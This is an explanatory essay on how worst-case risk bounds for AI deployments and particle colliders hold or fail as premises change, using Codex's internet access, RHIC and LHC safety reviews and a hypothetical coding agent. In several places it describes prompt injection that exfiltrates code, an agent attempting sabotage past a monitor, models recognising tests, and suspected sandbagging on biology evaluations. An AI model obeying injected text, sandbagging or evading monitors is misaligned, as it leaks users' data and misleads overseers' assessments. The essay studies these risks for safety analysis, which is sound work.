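# Updating risk bounds for AI deployments as evidence about hazards and environments changes

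## What a risk bound is and why rare hazards get one

A risk bound is a claim that the risk from some hazard is no higher than a stated level, given stated premises. Engineers and regulators use risk bounds for accidents too rare for their rates to be measured directly, such as damage to a reactor core, and AI developers have begun to make similar claims about severe harm from their models. Without a measured rate, these claims usually rely on worst-case reasoning, which depends on facts about the system and its surroundings. Those facts can change after the analysis is finished.

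Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a small example. At its release on 16 May 2025, each task ran in its own cloud container, with no internet connection while the agent was in control. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety document for the launch, covers four risks: a user might ask for something harmful, such as malware; the agent might make a mistake; it might claim to have finished work it had not done; or it might follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads, which is called a prompt injection. The document lists the lack of internet access as a mitigation for all of these except the false claims.

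Eighteen days later, OpenAI began letting users turn on internet access during tasks, according to an update to its launch announcement, *Introducing Codex* (2025). *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling users that access was off by default and that there were "complex tradeoffs".

Suppose someone had concluded in May that Codex was very unlikely to leak a user's private code. OpenAI put no number on this, but it reasoned similarly, writing that the model "cannot transmit data to external endpoints". The conclusion still holds for a user who leaves internet access off. For a user who turns it on, the main reason for the conclusion is gone, even if nobody has seen a leak. The model and its test results have not changed. In OpenAI's tests the model ignored prompt injections 98 per cent of the time, but in May the other 2 per cent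 would have occurred in a container that could not send data out. A leak may still be unlikely in June, but the May argument no longer shows that it is.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists many hazards in a table in its guidance on uncertainty in risk analysis, including internal fires, dam failure, tsunamis, fog, space weather and zebra mussels in a water intake. For Codex, one hazard is that an attacker gets the agent to send private code to an outside server.

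The deployment environment is everything around the model that affects the hazard: its tools, permissions and network access, the people who use it, the safeguards and monitoring, and the adversaries who might attack it. A premise is a statement about the system, its environment or the method that must be true for the bound to hold. "The agent has no network access" was a premise of the May argument. A premise is similar to a key assumption in the NRC's glossary of risk terms, which is a judgement in the analysis that could affect the results and therefore the decision.

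A bounding analysis replaces unknown quantities with deliberately unfavourable values, so that the result errs on the high side. To bound the risk from fire in one area of a nuclear plant, for instance, an analyst can use the maximum fire frequency and assume that every fire disables all the equipment there and that fire suppression never works. Both the likelihood and the outcome must be unfavourable; if only one is, the NRC classes the analysis as merely conservative. In a best estimate, the analyst instead looks for the most likely value and states its uncertainty. For the same fire, that means using realistic fire frequencies and assuming that suppression works as often as it is likely to.

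The threshold is the highest level of risk that the decision maker has said is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative threshold, under which the risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. The margin is the threshold divided by the bound. A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would leave a margin of five against that threshold.

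A hypothetical company runs a coding agent without network access and worries that an attacker will use prompt injection to steal its customer database. It will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a theft per year.

| Step | Ceiling in the bound | Best guess | Support for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 100,000 | 100,000 | A usage quota |
| Share of tasks with a hostile instruction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | A scan of past tasks, plus an allowance |
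| Share of hostile instructions that the agent follows | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | Attack tests, plus an allowance |
| Share of those that get the data out | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | The container has no network access |

Multiplying down the second column gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ expected thefts a year. The steps need not be independent, because each share is conditional on the step above it. The probability of at least one theft cannot exceed the expected number, so the company can state the bound as a probability of 5 in 100,000, which leaves a margin of 20. The best guesses multiply to 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 250 times lower. The last ceiling, a judgement about how often an isolated container leaks, lowers the bound the most and has the least data behind it. A stricter analyst might give the container less credit, just as the fire analyst gave none to the suppression system.

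### Why rare hazards get a bound

The most obvious reason rare hazards get a bound is that there are too few events to estimate their rate. A system exactly at the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would cause one such disaster every ten million years on average, and no deployment will run long enough to measure that rate. The NRC glossary states that the proportion of observed events is an unreliable guide to probability when events are sparse or nonexistent. A clean record is some evidence of safety, but a few months of it cannot distinguish an annual probability of one in a thousand from one in ten million.

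Full analysis also takes a lot of work. According to the NRC, a model of every way in which every component could fail would be too complex to manage, so analysts simplify by making pessimistic assumptions. They group similar initiating events and give each group characteristics at least as severe as those of any member. They assume that a safety system fails at the moment that leaves the operator the least time to react. The NRC does not define a bound as a percentile of a best estimate, such as the 95th, because an analyst would then have to do the best estimate first.

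A bound is often enough to decide whether to approve a deployment, because the decision depends on whether the risk is below a threshold. If the bound is below the threshold, the risk is too, and its exact value doesn't matter. If the bound is above the threshold, the risk may still be below it, because the assumptions behind the bound may be too pessimistic. The NRC therefore allows for a more detailed and realistic analysis when a conservative one exceeds its acceptance guidelines, which are its version of a threshold.

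A very pessimistic bound on one hazard can hide another hazard that matters more, and a table of upper bounds is a poor guide to where safety money should go. A bound also covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of. The NRC says that no analysis can address an unknown failure mode, so protection has to come from safety margins, several independent layers of defence, and monitoring. An analyst who treats the whole margin as spare room for known risks therefore leaves none for unknown ones.

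Many bounds contain no numbers. OpenAI sorts its models by capability level, and the level "High" in cybersecurity brings extra safeguards. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats a later Codex model as High because it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached that level, although it has no definitive evidence. This is a bounding judgement because it assigns the unfavourable value to an unknown capability, whereas a best estimate would use the more likely level.

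### What new evidence can do to a bound

New evidence can fall within what the bound already assumed, use up some of the margin, or falsify a premise.

Suppose monitoring at the invented company finds hostile instructions in 1 task out of 4,000. The best estimate rises two and a half times, but the bound stays the same because its calculation already allowed for 1 in 1,000. Any rate below that ceiling is consistent with the bound. Bounds therefore need revising less often than best estimates, which change with each new measurement.

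Suppose that testers find a phrasing that the agent follows one time in five. This exceeds the ceiling of one in 20, so the old bound of 5 in 100,000 is no longer justified. The analyst can update that row of the table and leave the others alone, which raises the bound fourfold to 2 in 10,000 and cuts the margin from 20 to 5. The deployment still passes, but another fourfold increase would reduce the margin to 1.25.

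Once the company switches on internet access, nothing supports the ceiling in the last row. With no argument that stolen data will stay inside, the only safe assumption is that it always gets out. Combined with the testers' one in five in the row above, this gives 20 expected thefts a year, 20,000 times the threshold. That figure results from losing a premise without replacing it, and is not a forecast. The scan of past tasks no longer supports the second ceiling either, because an agent that browses the web will meet more hostile text than one that reads only its user's files.

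Strictly speaking, the testers also falsified a premise, that the agent follows at most one hostile instruction in 20. The practical difference is whether the rest of the argument still holds once the analyst corrects the faulty part. The analyst can simply recalculate the bound if only one ceiling was wrong and evidence supports a replacement, but needs a new argument if the network barrier is missing.

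The materials for a risk bound exist. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Agent internet access*, users can restrict the agent to a list of approved domains and to request types that normally fetch data rather than submit it. In the documentation's example of the danger, a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub contains a hidden command that sends the user's latest commit message to an attacker's server. The limit on request types would block that command, but the approved list is weaker protection than it looks because OpenAI's preset list of common domains includes GitHub, where strangers can post text for the agent to read, and users may choose to allow every domain. The agent's lack of a connection was a single fact that anyone could check, but the protection that replaces it depends on each user's settings and on the contents of each site on the list.

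Evidence can undo a qualitative bound in the same way. OpenAI's earlier models stayed below High in cybersecurity because each fell short on at least one of three evaluations that OpenAI considers necessary for that level. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was High. It did not conclude that the model was High, because passing is necessary but not sufficient.

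### What changes around an AI model

Within nine months of Codex's launch, almost everything about it that a risk bound could depend on had changed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had placed the first model, codex-1, below High in every category it tracked. By the end of that period, its successors included GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treats as High in both cybersecurity and biology. The users changed on the same day as the network setting, when OpenAI opened Codex to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. Network access also gave the agent new tools, since it can download and install software in the middle of a task. Permissions can vary from one command to the next. On a user's own computer, the agent works inside a sandbox by default, but the user can approve a command that runs outside it with full access.

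Safeguards also change, sometimes under a similar name. OpenAI's September 2025 system card for GPT-5-Codex listed "configurable network access" as a mitigation, whereas the May document had listed the absence of network access as one. Adversaries respond to these changes, and an agent that reads the open web gives them more places to leave instructions for it.

Most of these changes require only a software release or a click, so they arrive within weeks. Some happen without any decision by the organisation responsible for the deployment. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. At the Codex launch, OpenAI told developers that it would regularly update the model behind the name codex-mini-latest, so a firm using that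 name would get a new model without changing its own code. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover what a model can do after training it, and sometimes after deploying it. A premise about capability can therefore turn out to be false even when nothing in the deployment has changed.

Dams and reactor sites change more slowly than AI deployments. Coastlines erode over years, and a new pump has to be designed, bought and installed. Lee and colleagues describe the safety argument in classical engineering as largely settled once the system passes validation, until the next design change or certification cycle. Reactors do change, and the NRC uses the term "living PRA" for a probabilistic risk assessment that analysts continuously update to match the plant. But a reactor operator usually has time to examine a modification before it takes effect. By contrast, Codex users had internet access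 less than three weeks after OpenAI published a safety document that relied on them not having it.

### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Buhl and colleagues divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A risk bound can serve as the central claim, with its premises written into the scope. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and the software around the model, and requires a new safety case once improvements exceed that allowance. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that work on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of deployment, whereas in older safety-critical industries the safety case accompanies a system from early development until its retirement.

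A risk report is a developer's periodic published assessment of catastrophic risk from its models. It can cover several models and hazards at once, whereas a safety case is an argument that one system is safe in one setting. The report covers models and evidence only up to its coverage date, so a model or permission introduced later is outside the assessment, even if the report is still the newest one available.

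## Choosing a form of bounding argument and writing down its premises

How long a bound stays valid depends largely on the kind of argument behind it. An analyst can assume the worst at every uncertain step, dismiss a hazard as too rare or too mild to matter, point to natural events that would already have caused the harm, show that the system lacks an ability the harm requires, or set an upper limit for each of several steps and multiply the limits. Real assessments usually combine these arguments. Each rests on different premises, so different evidence can invalidate it.

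### The worst-case envelope

A worst-case envelope is the simplest form of bounding analysis, and it sets every unknown to its worst plausible value. If the result is tolerable, so is every other combination of values inside the envelope, and nobody has to work out which combination is right.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, could make a microscopic black hole that would grow inside the Earth. They made a worst-case assumption at each uncertain point. For growth inside the Earth, they assumed the fastest possible rate. They also used the survival of old, dense stars as evidence that dangerous black holes do not exist, and there they assumed the slowest rate, because a slow-growing black hole could remain in a star for a long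 time without destroying it. The worst-case growth rate therefore differed between the two parts of the argument.

It is easy to get this direction wrong, because the same assumption can be pessimistic in one calculation and optimistic in another. The hypothetical company with the coding agent assumes that up to 1 task in 1,000 contains a hostile instruction, which is pessimistic when the company is predicting thefts. If the company uses the same rate to claim that its agent resisted 100 attacks in the last 100,000 tasks, the rate is optimistic, because at the more likely rate of 1 in 10,000 the agent faced only ten attacks.

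An envelope holds only if each range contains the true value and the model includes every process that matters. A measurement outside a range invalidates the envelope, though the analyst can often widen the range and recalculate. An omitted process is a more serious problem. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954 that yielded 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy, and setting every number in the model to its unfavourable end would not have corrected the omission.

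The analyst also has to decide which assumptions are too implausible to consider. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety review of an earlier collider, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues write that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Similarly, an attacker with unlimited skill and time would always defeat an AI agent, so a useful envelope has to exclude that attacker, and the reason for the exclusion is one of the argument's premises.

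### Screening out a hazard

Some hazards need no detailed analysis because a rough calculation puts them below a cutoff for likelihood or severity. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) gives an example of each, both about magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might destroy protons. In theory, monopoles that do this would weigh at least 10¹⁵ GeV, about 70 billion times the energy of an LHC collision, so the LHC could not make them. An earlier CERN study assumed that a lighter kind existed anyway and found that one would destroy only about a microgram of matter before leaving the Earth.

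A screen depends on its rough calculation, its cutoff, and the amount of exposure. The calculation can fail when the science changes. In their review, Jaffe and colleagues estimated the strength of gravity in the collisions at 10⁻²² of the nuclear force, which seemed to rule out black holes. But in some later theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity could become strong at the energy of the LHC. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study of the dispute, calls the physicists' 1999 safety pronouncements "substantially mistaken".

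The cutoff has to suit the size of the harm. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) compares collider risks with a British rule for nuclear waste, under which operators must keep reducing a risk until it is below one in a million per year. The accidents covered by that rule would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling the same tolerance to the world's population gives a cutoff of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. This scaling treats a certain loss of five lives as no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing five billion, and the head of one of the physics panels called that kind of multiplication "absurd". Without some such comparison, though, it is hard to see how anyone could choose a cutoff for a catastrophe.

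Exposure is the easiest of these premises to overlook. One group of physicists bounded the chance that a collider would destroy the Earth at 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a ten-year run, and concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent points out that this does not follow, because if the risk were as high as the bound, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years would be one. An AI developer could make the same mistake by screening out a hazard in a small trial and then leaving it out when use grows a thousandfold.

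### The argument from natural history

If a process has already happened many times in nature without the feared result, a machine that repeats the process should be safe too. Physicists used this argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and later for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

RHIC collides gold nuclei. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history, reports that as the collider neared completion in 1999, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in print a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might produce strangelets. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb nucleus after nucleus until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. Wilczek thought such a disaster implausible, but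 the press took up the story.

Jaffe, Wilczek and colleagues argued that comparable collisions had already happened on the Moon without destroying it. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei such as iron. The Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. They estimated that about 6 × 10¹⁰ sufficiently energetic collisions between iron nuclei happen there every second, or 10²⁸ over the Moon's life. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

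The raw ratio of those numbers is about 2 in 10¹⁷, but the comparison also assumes that iron is a fair substitute for gold and that strangelets would survive on the Moon. A cosmic-ray collision there would throw them into the rock at great speed, which might break them up. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, shows how much the published bounds depended on which natural collisions counted as equivalent.

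| Natural collisions accepted as equivalent | Bound on catastrophe over ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold on iron, at the same lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| Only nuclei about as heavy as gold on each other | No bound |

The last row is the closest match to the experiment. A second group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, avoided the problem of speed by looking at collisions in open space. Strangelets from these collisions would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, so the low rate of supernovae gave a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸. But that bound holds only if strangelets last long enough to reach a star, and one that decayed after a second could still do damage on Earth.

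Kent argues that anyone who puts the probability of a catastrophe below some level must also put the probability that any hypothesis behind the claim is wrong below that level. A hypothesis with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong cannot by itself support a bound of two in a hundred billion. He also found that the reviewers' argument relied on a premise about where strangelets might end up. They had called positively charged strangelets harmless because ordinary nuclei would repel them. That repulsion might not be enough inside the Sun, and people do reuse laboratory parts in space probes, which might carry strangelets there.

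None of this showed that RHIC was dangerous. Kent was deliberately playing devil's advocate, and he did not challenge the theoretical case that dangerous strangelets do not exist. Jaffe and colleagues considered that case sufficient without the lunar bounds. But they had first described some of those bounds as leaving a comfortable margin of error, and they withdrew such descriptions after his criticism. According to Kent, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version of their paper, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

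The LHC brought higher energies and the worry about black holes. A 2003 CERN report had relied on Hawking radiation, a quantum process that should make a tiny black hole evaporate almost at once. Physicists broadly agree that the process is real, but Ellis and colleagues, who formed CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group, acknowledge that no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect it directly. So they also considered what would happen if black holes were stable.

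The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions is evidence about fast black holes, but the concern was slow ones, so it did not cover this possibility, although it seemed to. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays, each with at least the energy of an LHC collision, have struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. However, a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

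Giddings and Mangano first considered black holes that carry an electric charge. These would lose energy to the matter around them and stop inside the Earth, or inside the Sun if they were too heavy for the Earth to stop. Both bodies have lasted billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. It would scatter off roughly one particle as it passed through the Earth, and neither the Earth nor the Sun would stop it.

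A newly made black hole would usually be charged, and it would lose its charge through a quantum process based on much the same principles as Hawking radiation. If those principles hold, the black hole evaporates; otherwise it probably keeps its charge and the old argument applies. A black hole could be both stable and neutral only if Hawking radiation failed while the process that removes charge still worked, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens. They assumed it anyway and looked for a natural test that would cover it.

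They found one in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop neutral black holes. The outcome depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the life of the solar system. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars known to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap between about 15 and 200 ångströms, so together they cover every possible distance.

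The conclusion was still that the LHC was safe, but almost all of the premises were new. They included the ages of particular stars, the ability of dense matter to stop a neutral object, and the number of cosmic rays that get through the magnetic fields around those stars.

New data could also strengthen an old argument. After the 1999 review, RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei, and the model that fit the gold collisions fit these equally well. Ellis and colleagues took this as support for treating iron as a substitute for gold. They also found that particle speeds at RHIC varied at least as widely as the lunar argument had assumed. RHIC had measured ordinary particles, so applying the results to strangelets still required an inference. For the LHC, the group planned to test the model on roughly the first thousand heavy-ion collisions.

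The analysis has to be redone for a still larger collider. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) recalculated how many black holes a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy would make and how many the Earth would trap. They also added astrophysical sources that earlier work had not considered. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent to natural history is an earlier deployment that passed without incident. The same difficulty arises if the old conditions lack the feature that makes the new ones dangerous.

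### The argument from inability

In an inability argument, the developer claims that a system could not cause the harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch a version in which the developer breaks this claim into capability red lines, which are abilities the model would need to cause a catastrophe, and tests whether the model has crossed any. OpenAI reasoned in much the same way when it rated earlier Codex models below High because each had failed a test necessary for that rating.

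The argument works only if the red lines cover every route to the harm, the tests bring out the best the model can do, and the deployed model is no more capable than the tested one. The last premise can fail even if the model itself doesn't change, because the model's abilities also depend on its tools and on its scaffolding, the software that lets it plan, run programs and retry.

Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each half the time. It completes the attack in about 1 attempt in 1,000. A developer then adds software that detects failures and allows up to three tries at each step. If the tries are independent, the model succeeds at each step 87.5 per cent of the time and completes the attack in about 26 per cent of attempts. An estimate based only on tests of the bare model would be too low by a factor of more than 250.

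The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes an allowance for future improvement, which is meant to deal with this. The developer leaves room for further training and better scaffolding by testing against a stricter threshold than the argument needs, and extrapolates trends to decide how much room is needed. If progress is faster than the trend, the allowance runs out early. Feakins and colleagues criticise another published cyber inability argument for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. The missing argument would have to explain why a system that fails the tests is unable to attack, and it would contain most of the premises.

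OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, and in August 2026 the same issue came up one level higher, at Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments of the then-unreleased Astra, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By the launch, OpenAI was definite. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra states that the model meets the Critical threshold because "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The capability, as defined, therefore depends on the deployment environment.

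OpenAI's latest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, again uses definite terms. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the assessment in his newsletter, thezvi. OpenAI "determined" that both models covered, Astra and Sol, are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and that only Astra is High in AI self-improvement. This wording reports a finding about capability, whereas "cannot rule out" expresses a precaution that later tests could reverse.

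Once a model has crossed a red line, its developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause the harm and has to rely on safeguards instead. Before the first Astra launch, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would initially have access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to give the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. Any bound on cyber misuse now has to include that group's membership among its premises.

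Assigning the higher category is a sound rule when the evidence is visibly ambiguous, but it doesn't help when the developer wrongly rules out a level because of low scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests (evaluation awareness) than its predecessor. Mowshowitz suspects the model of sandbagging, or performing below its ability, on biology tests. OpenAI's results suggested little progress there, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. The disagreement could be due to differences between the tests, and two experts also judged the model weak at devising threats. Even so, a low score supports a bound only if the model was trying, while a high score demonstrates the ability even if the model held back on other tests.

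Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI has no level above Critical to test for. A model that is already Critical can therefore become much better at cyberattacks without its classification changing.

### The product of bounded factors

When a disaster requires several things to happen, an analyst can put an upper bound on the probability of each and multiply the bounds. The strangelet scenario required strange matter to be stable in bulk, small pieces of it to last long enough, heavy-ion collisions to produce such pieces, and the stable form to have a negative charge. Jaffe and colleagues considered each of these unlikely but did not assign probabilities. Anthropic also breaks risks into factors in its assessments of AI models.

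For three steps, the general rule is

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

Each ceiling must therefore apply in cases where the earlier steps have already happened. A monitor that misses 1 in 10 ordinary mistakes may miss a much larger share of deliberate attempts by a model that knows how to hide them.

Suppose an AI agent attempts sabotage with probability at most 0.1, the monitor misses the attempt with probability at most 0.1, and the access controls fail to stop it with probability at most 0.1. The product of these ceilings is 0.001. Suppose also that the first two ceilings came from tests and relied on the premise that the agent cannot distinguish a test from real work. Researchers then find that it can. The agent may have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and the monitor may have performed well because the sabotage in them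 was easy to spot. If both ceilings rise to 0.5, the product becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, which is 25 times the original.

An analyst who corrected only the first ceiling would get 0.005 and report a fivefold increase. A reader could not see the error in a table that listed only the factors and their values. To avoid it, the analyst needs to record which premises support each factor so that, given evidence against a premise, they can find every factor that uses it.

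Lines of argument that look separate can also share assumptions. Kent makes this point about RHIC, where the cosmic-ray bounds also relied on theory. An error in the theory could therefore weaken both the bounds and the theoretical arguments, which some people suggested were more reassuring together than either alone.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Every bound so far gives the risk on the condition that the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write the full probability as

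P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, which is nearly all of the total risk of about one in a million. A better analysis that cut the report's own figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would lower the total by only 0.1 per cent.

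Suppose a reviewer finds a mistake in one of the report's spreadsheets. The authors correct it, and their result is still 10⁻⁹. But the mistake is evidence about how carefully they worked, so the reader raises the chance of another serious flaw to 1 in 100. The second term becomes 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵, and the total risk rises tenfold. If the threshold were 5 × 10⁻⁶, a deployment that passed before the discovery would now fail.

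A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not an especially pessimistic starting estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a model of biomedical publishing in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Some fields may have lower error rates, but the supernova argument for RHIC had about 30 steps, and even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake.

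The safety argument for the RHIC particle collider contained a flaw. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see an intact Earth even in a universe where planet-destroying disasters were common. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The conclusion held despite the flaw, which is a reason not to infer from a flaw in a safety argument that disaster is likely.

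P(X|not A) is the hardest term in the formula to defend because it measures how dangerous the world is if the main reason for thinking it safe is wrong. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody knew its value for the LHC. The formula is more reliable for showing which term dominates and how the total changes after a discovery than for producing a final number.

They also suggest looking for errors in three places. The underlying theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or the calculation may be wrong. For an AI system, the theory might be that test scores predict what the system can do in the world. The model might be a list of the routes an attacker could take, and the calculation might be a script that scores the tests.

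A second argument helps if it can be right when the first is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the example falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. Giddings and Mangano's case was layered in this way, since the evidence from stars was needed only if black holes failed to evaporate and also lost their charge. Independent reviewers are harder to find than independent arguments. Four of the five members of the 2008 LHC group, including Mangano, worked in CERN's Theory Division.

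### A premise list for one deployment

Buhl and colleagues suggest recording the scope of a safety case in two parts, a specification of the system and the assumptions under which the case holds. The list below does this for the original version of the hypothetical company's coding agent, which had no network access. Multiplying ceilings gave a bound on the risk of customer database theft of 5 in 100,000 per year, below the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

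| Premise | What it supports | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| The only route to theft under consideration is prompt injection of this agent | The scope of the bound | Use of the bound to cover another route, such as a dishonest employee |
| A quota limits use to 100,000 tasks a year | Number of tasks | A higher quota, or a second team outside it |
| The agent reads only the company's code and its users' files | Share of tasks with a hostile instruction | A connection to customer emails, public bug reports or the web |
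| The scan of past tasks misses no more hostile text than the allowance covers | Share of tasks with a hostile instruction | Planted examples that the scan fails to find |
| The model, its tools and its scaffolding are the ones that testers examined | Share of instructions followed; share that get data out | A supplier's model update, a new tool or a new retry loop |
| Testers were at least as capable as likely attackers, and the agent behaves in use as it did in tests | Share of instructions followed | An attack that succeeds more than 1 time in 20, or signs that the agent recognises tests |
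| The container has no network connection and no other outlet, such as a shared folder | Share that get data out; share of tasks with a hostile instruction | A settings change, or a report of an escape |
| The database holds the same kind of data as when the company set its threshold | The threshold | The addition of medical or payment records |
| The chance of a serious flaw in the argument is below 1 in 105 | The whole bound | An error in the method, even one that barely changes the result |

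The figure in the last row comes from the formula of Ord and colleagues. If the company believes that the yearly chance of theft would be 1 in 10 were its argument flawed, then even with a margin of 20, the total stays under the threshold only while the chance of a flaw is below about 0.0095, or 1 in 105.

Two premises each support two ceilings, and if either premise fails, the analyst must revisit both ceilings that depend on it. Each row should also name a person who would learn of the change and give the date of the last check, because monitoring works only if somebody is responsible for it.

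## Bounding from an incident-free record and carrying the bound to a new environment

If the hypothetical company's coding agent has completed 30,000 tasks and nobody has stolen any data, the company can use that record to put an upper limit on the theft rate per task, without listing attack routes or multiplying ceilings. The limit depends on the exposure, which is the number of tasks in which a theft could have occurred, and on the operational profile, which is the mix of task types the agent handled. If that mix changes, the same record may support only a much looser limit.

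### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of an incident on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing n of them without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 30,000 clean tasks it gives a bound of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The 95 per cent means that a system with an incident rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing those tasks without an incident. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which can't be calculated without a prior for the rate.

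When incidents have occurred, a larger number replaces the 3. It comes from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The bound becomes 4.74/n after one incident and 7.75/n after three. One theft in 30,000 tasks would therefore raise the company's bound to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the company would need a record of 47,400 tasks with no second theft to return to 10⁻⁴. Small tests also need more trials when failures occur. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies on a simulated robot, showing with 90 per cent confidence that a policy fails less than 5 per cent of the time takes 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do.

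Extending a test after a failure weakens the guarantee slightly. Suppose the company plans to run 30,000 tasks and, if exactly one incident occurs, to continue to 47,400. An agent whose true rate is exactly 10⁻⁴ now has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with this by computing an upper bound after each test in such a way that all the bounds are very likely to hold together. A tester can then stop whenever the current bound falls below the threshold. The bounds are on the chance that the next input will trigger a failure nobody has seen before, which matters most to a developer who repairs each failure as it appears.

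After a developer repairs a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the repair changed nothing, than to discard the old record and start from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright for this in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

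The rule also counts only the incidents that somebody notices. If the company's monitoring would catch half of all thefts, a clean record of 30,000 tasks gives the same bound as 15,000 fully monitored tasks, which is twice as high. Public counts of AI incidents also leave out the ones nobody notices.

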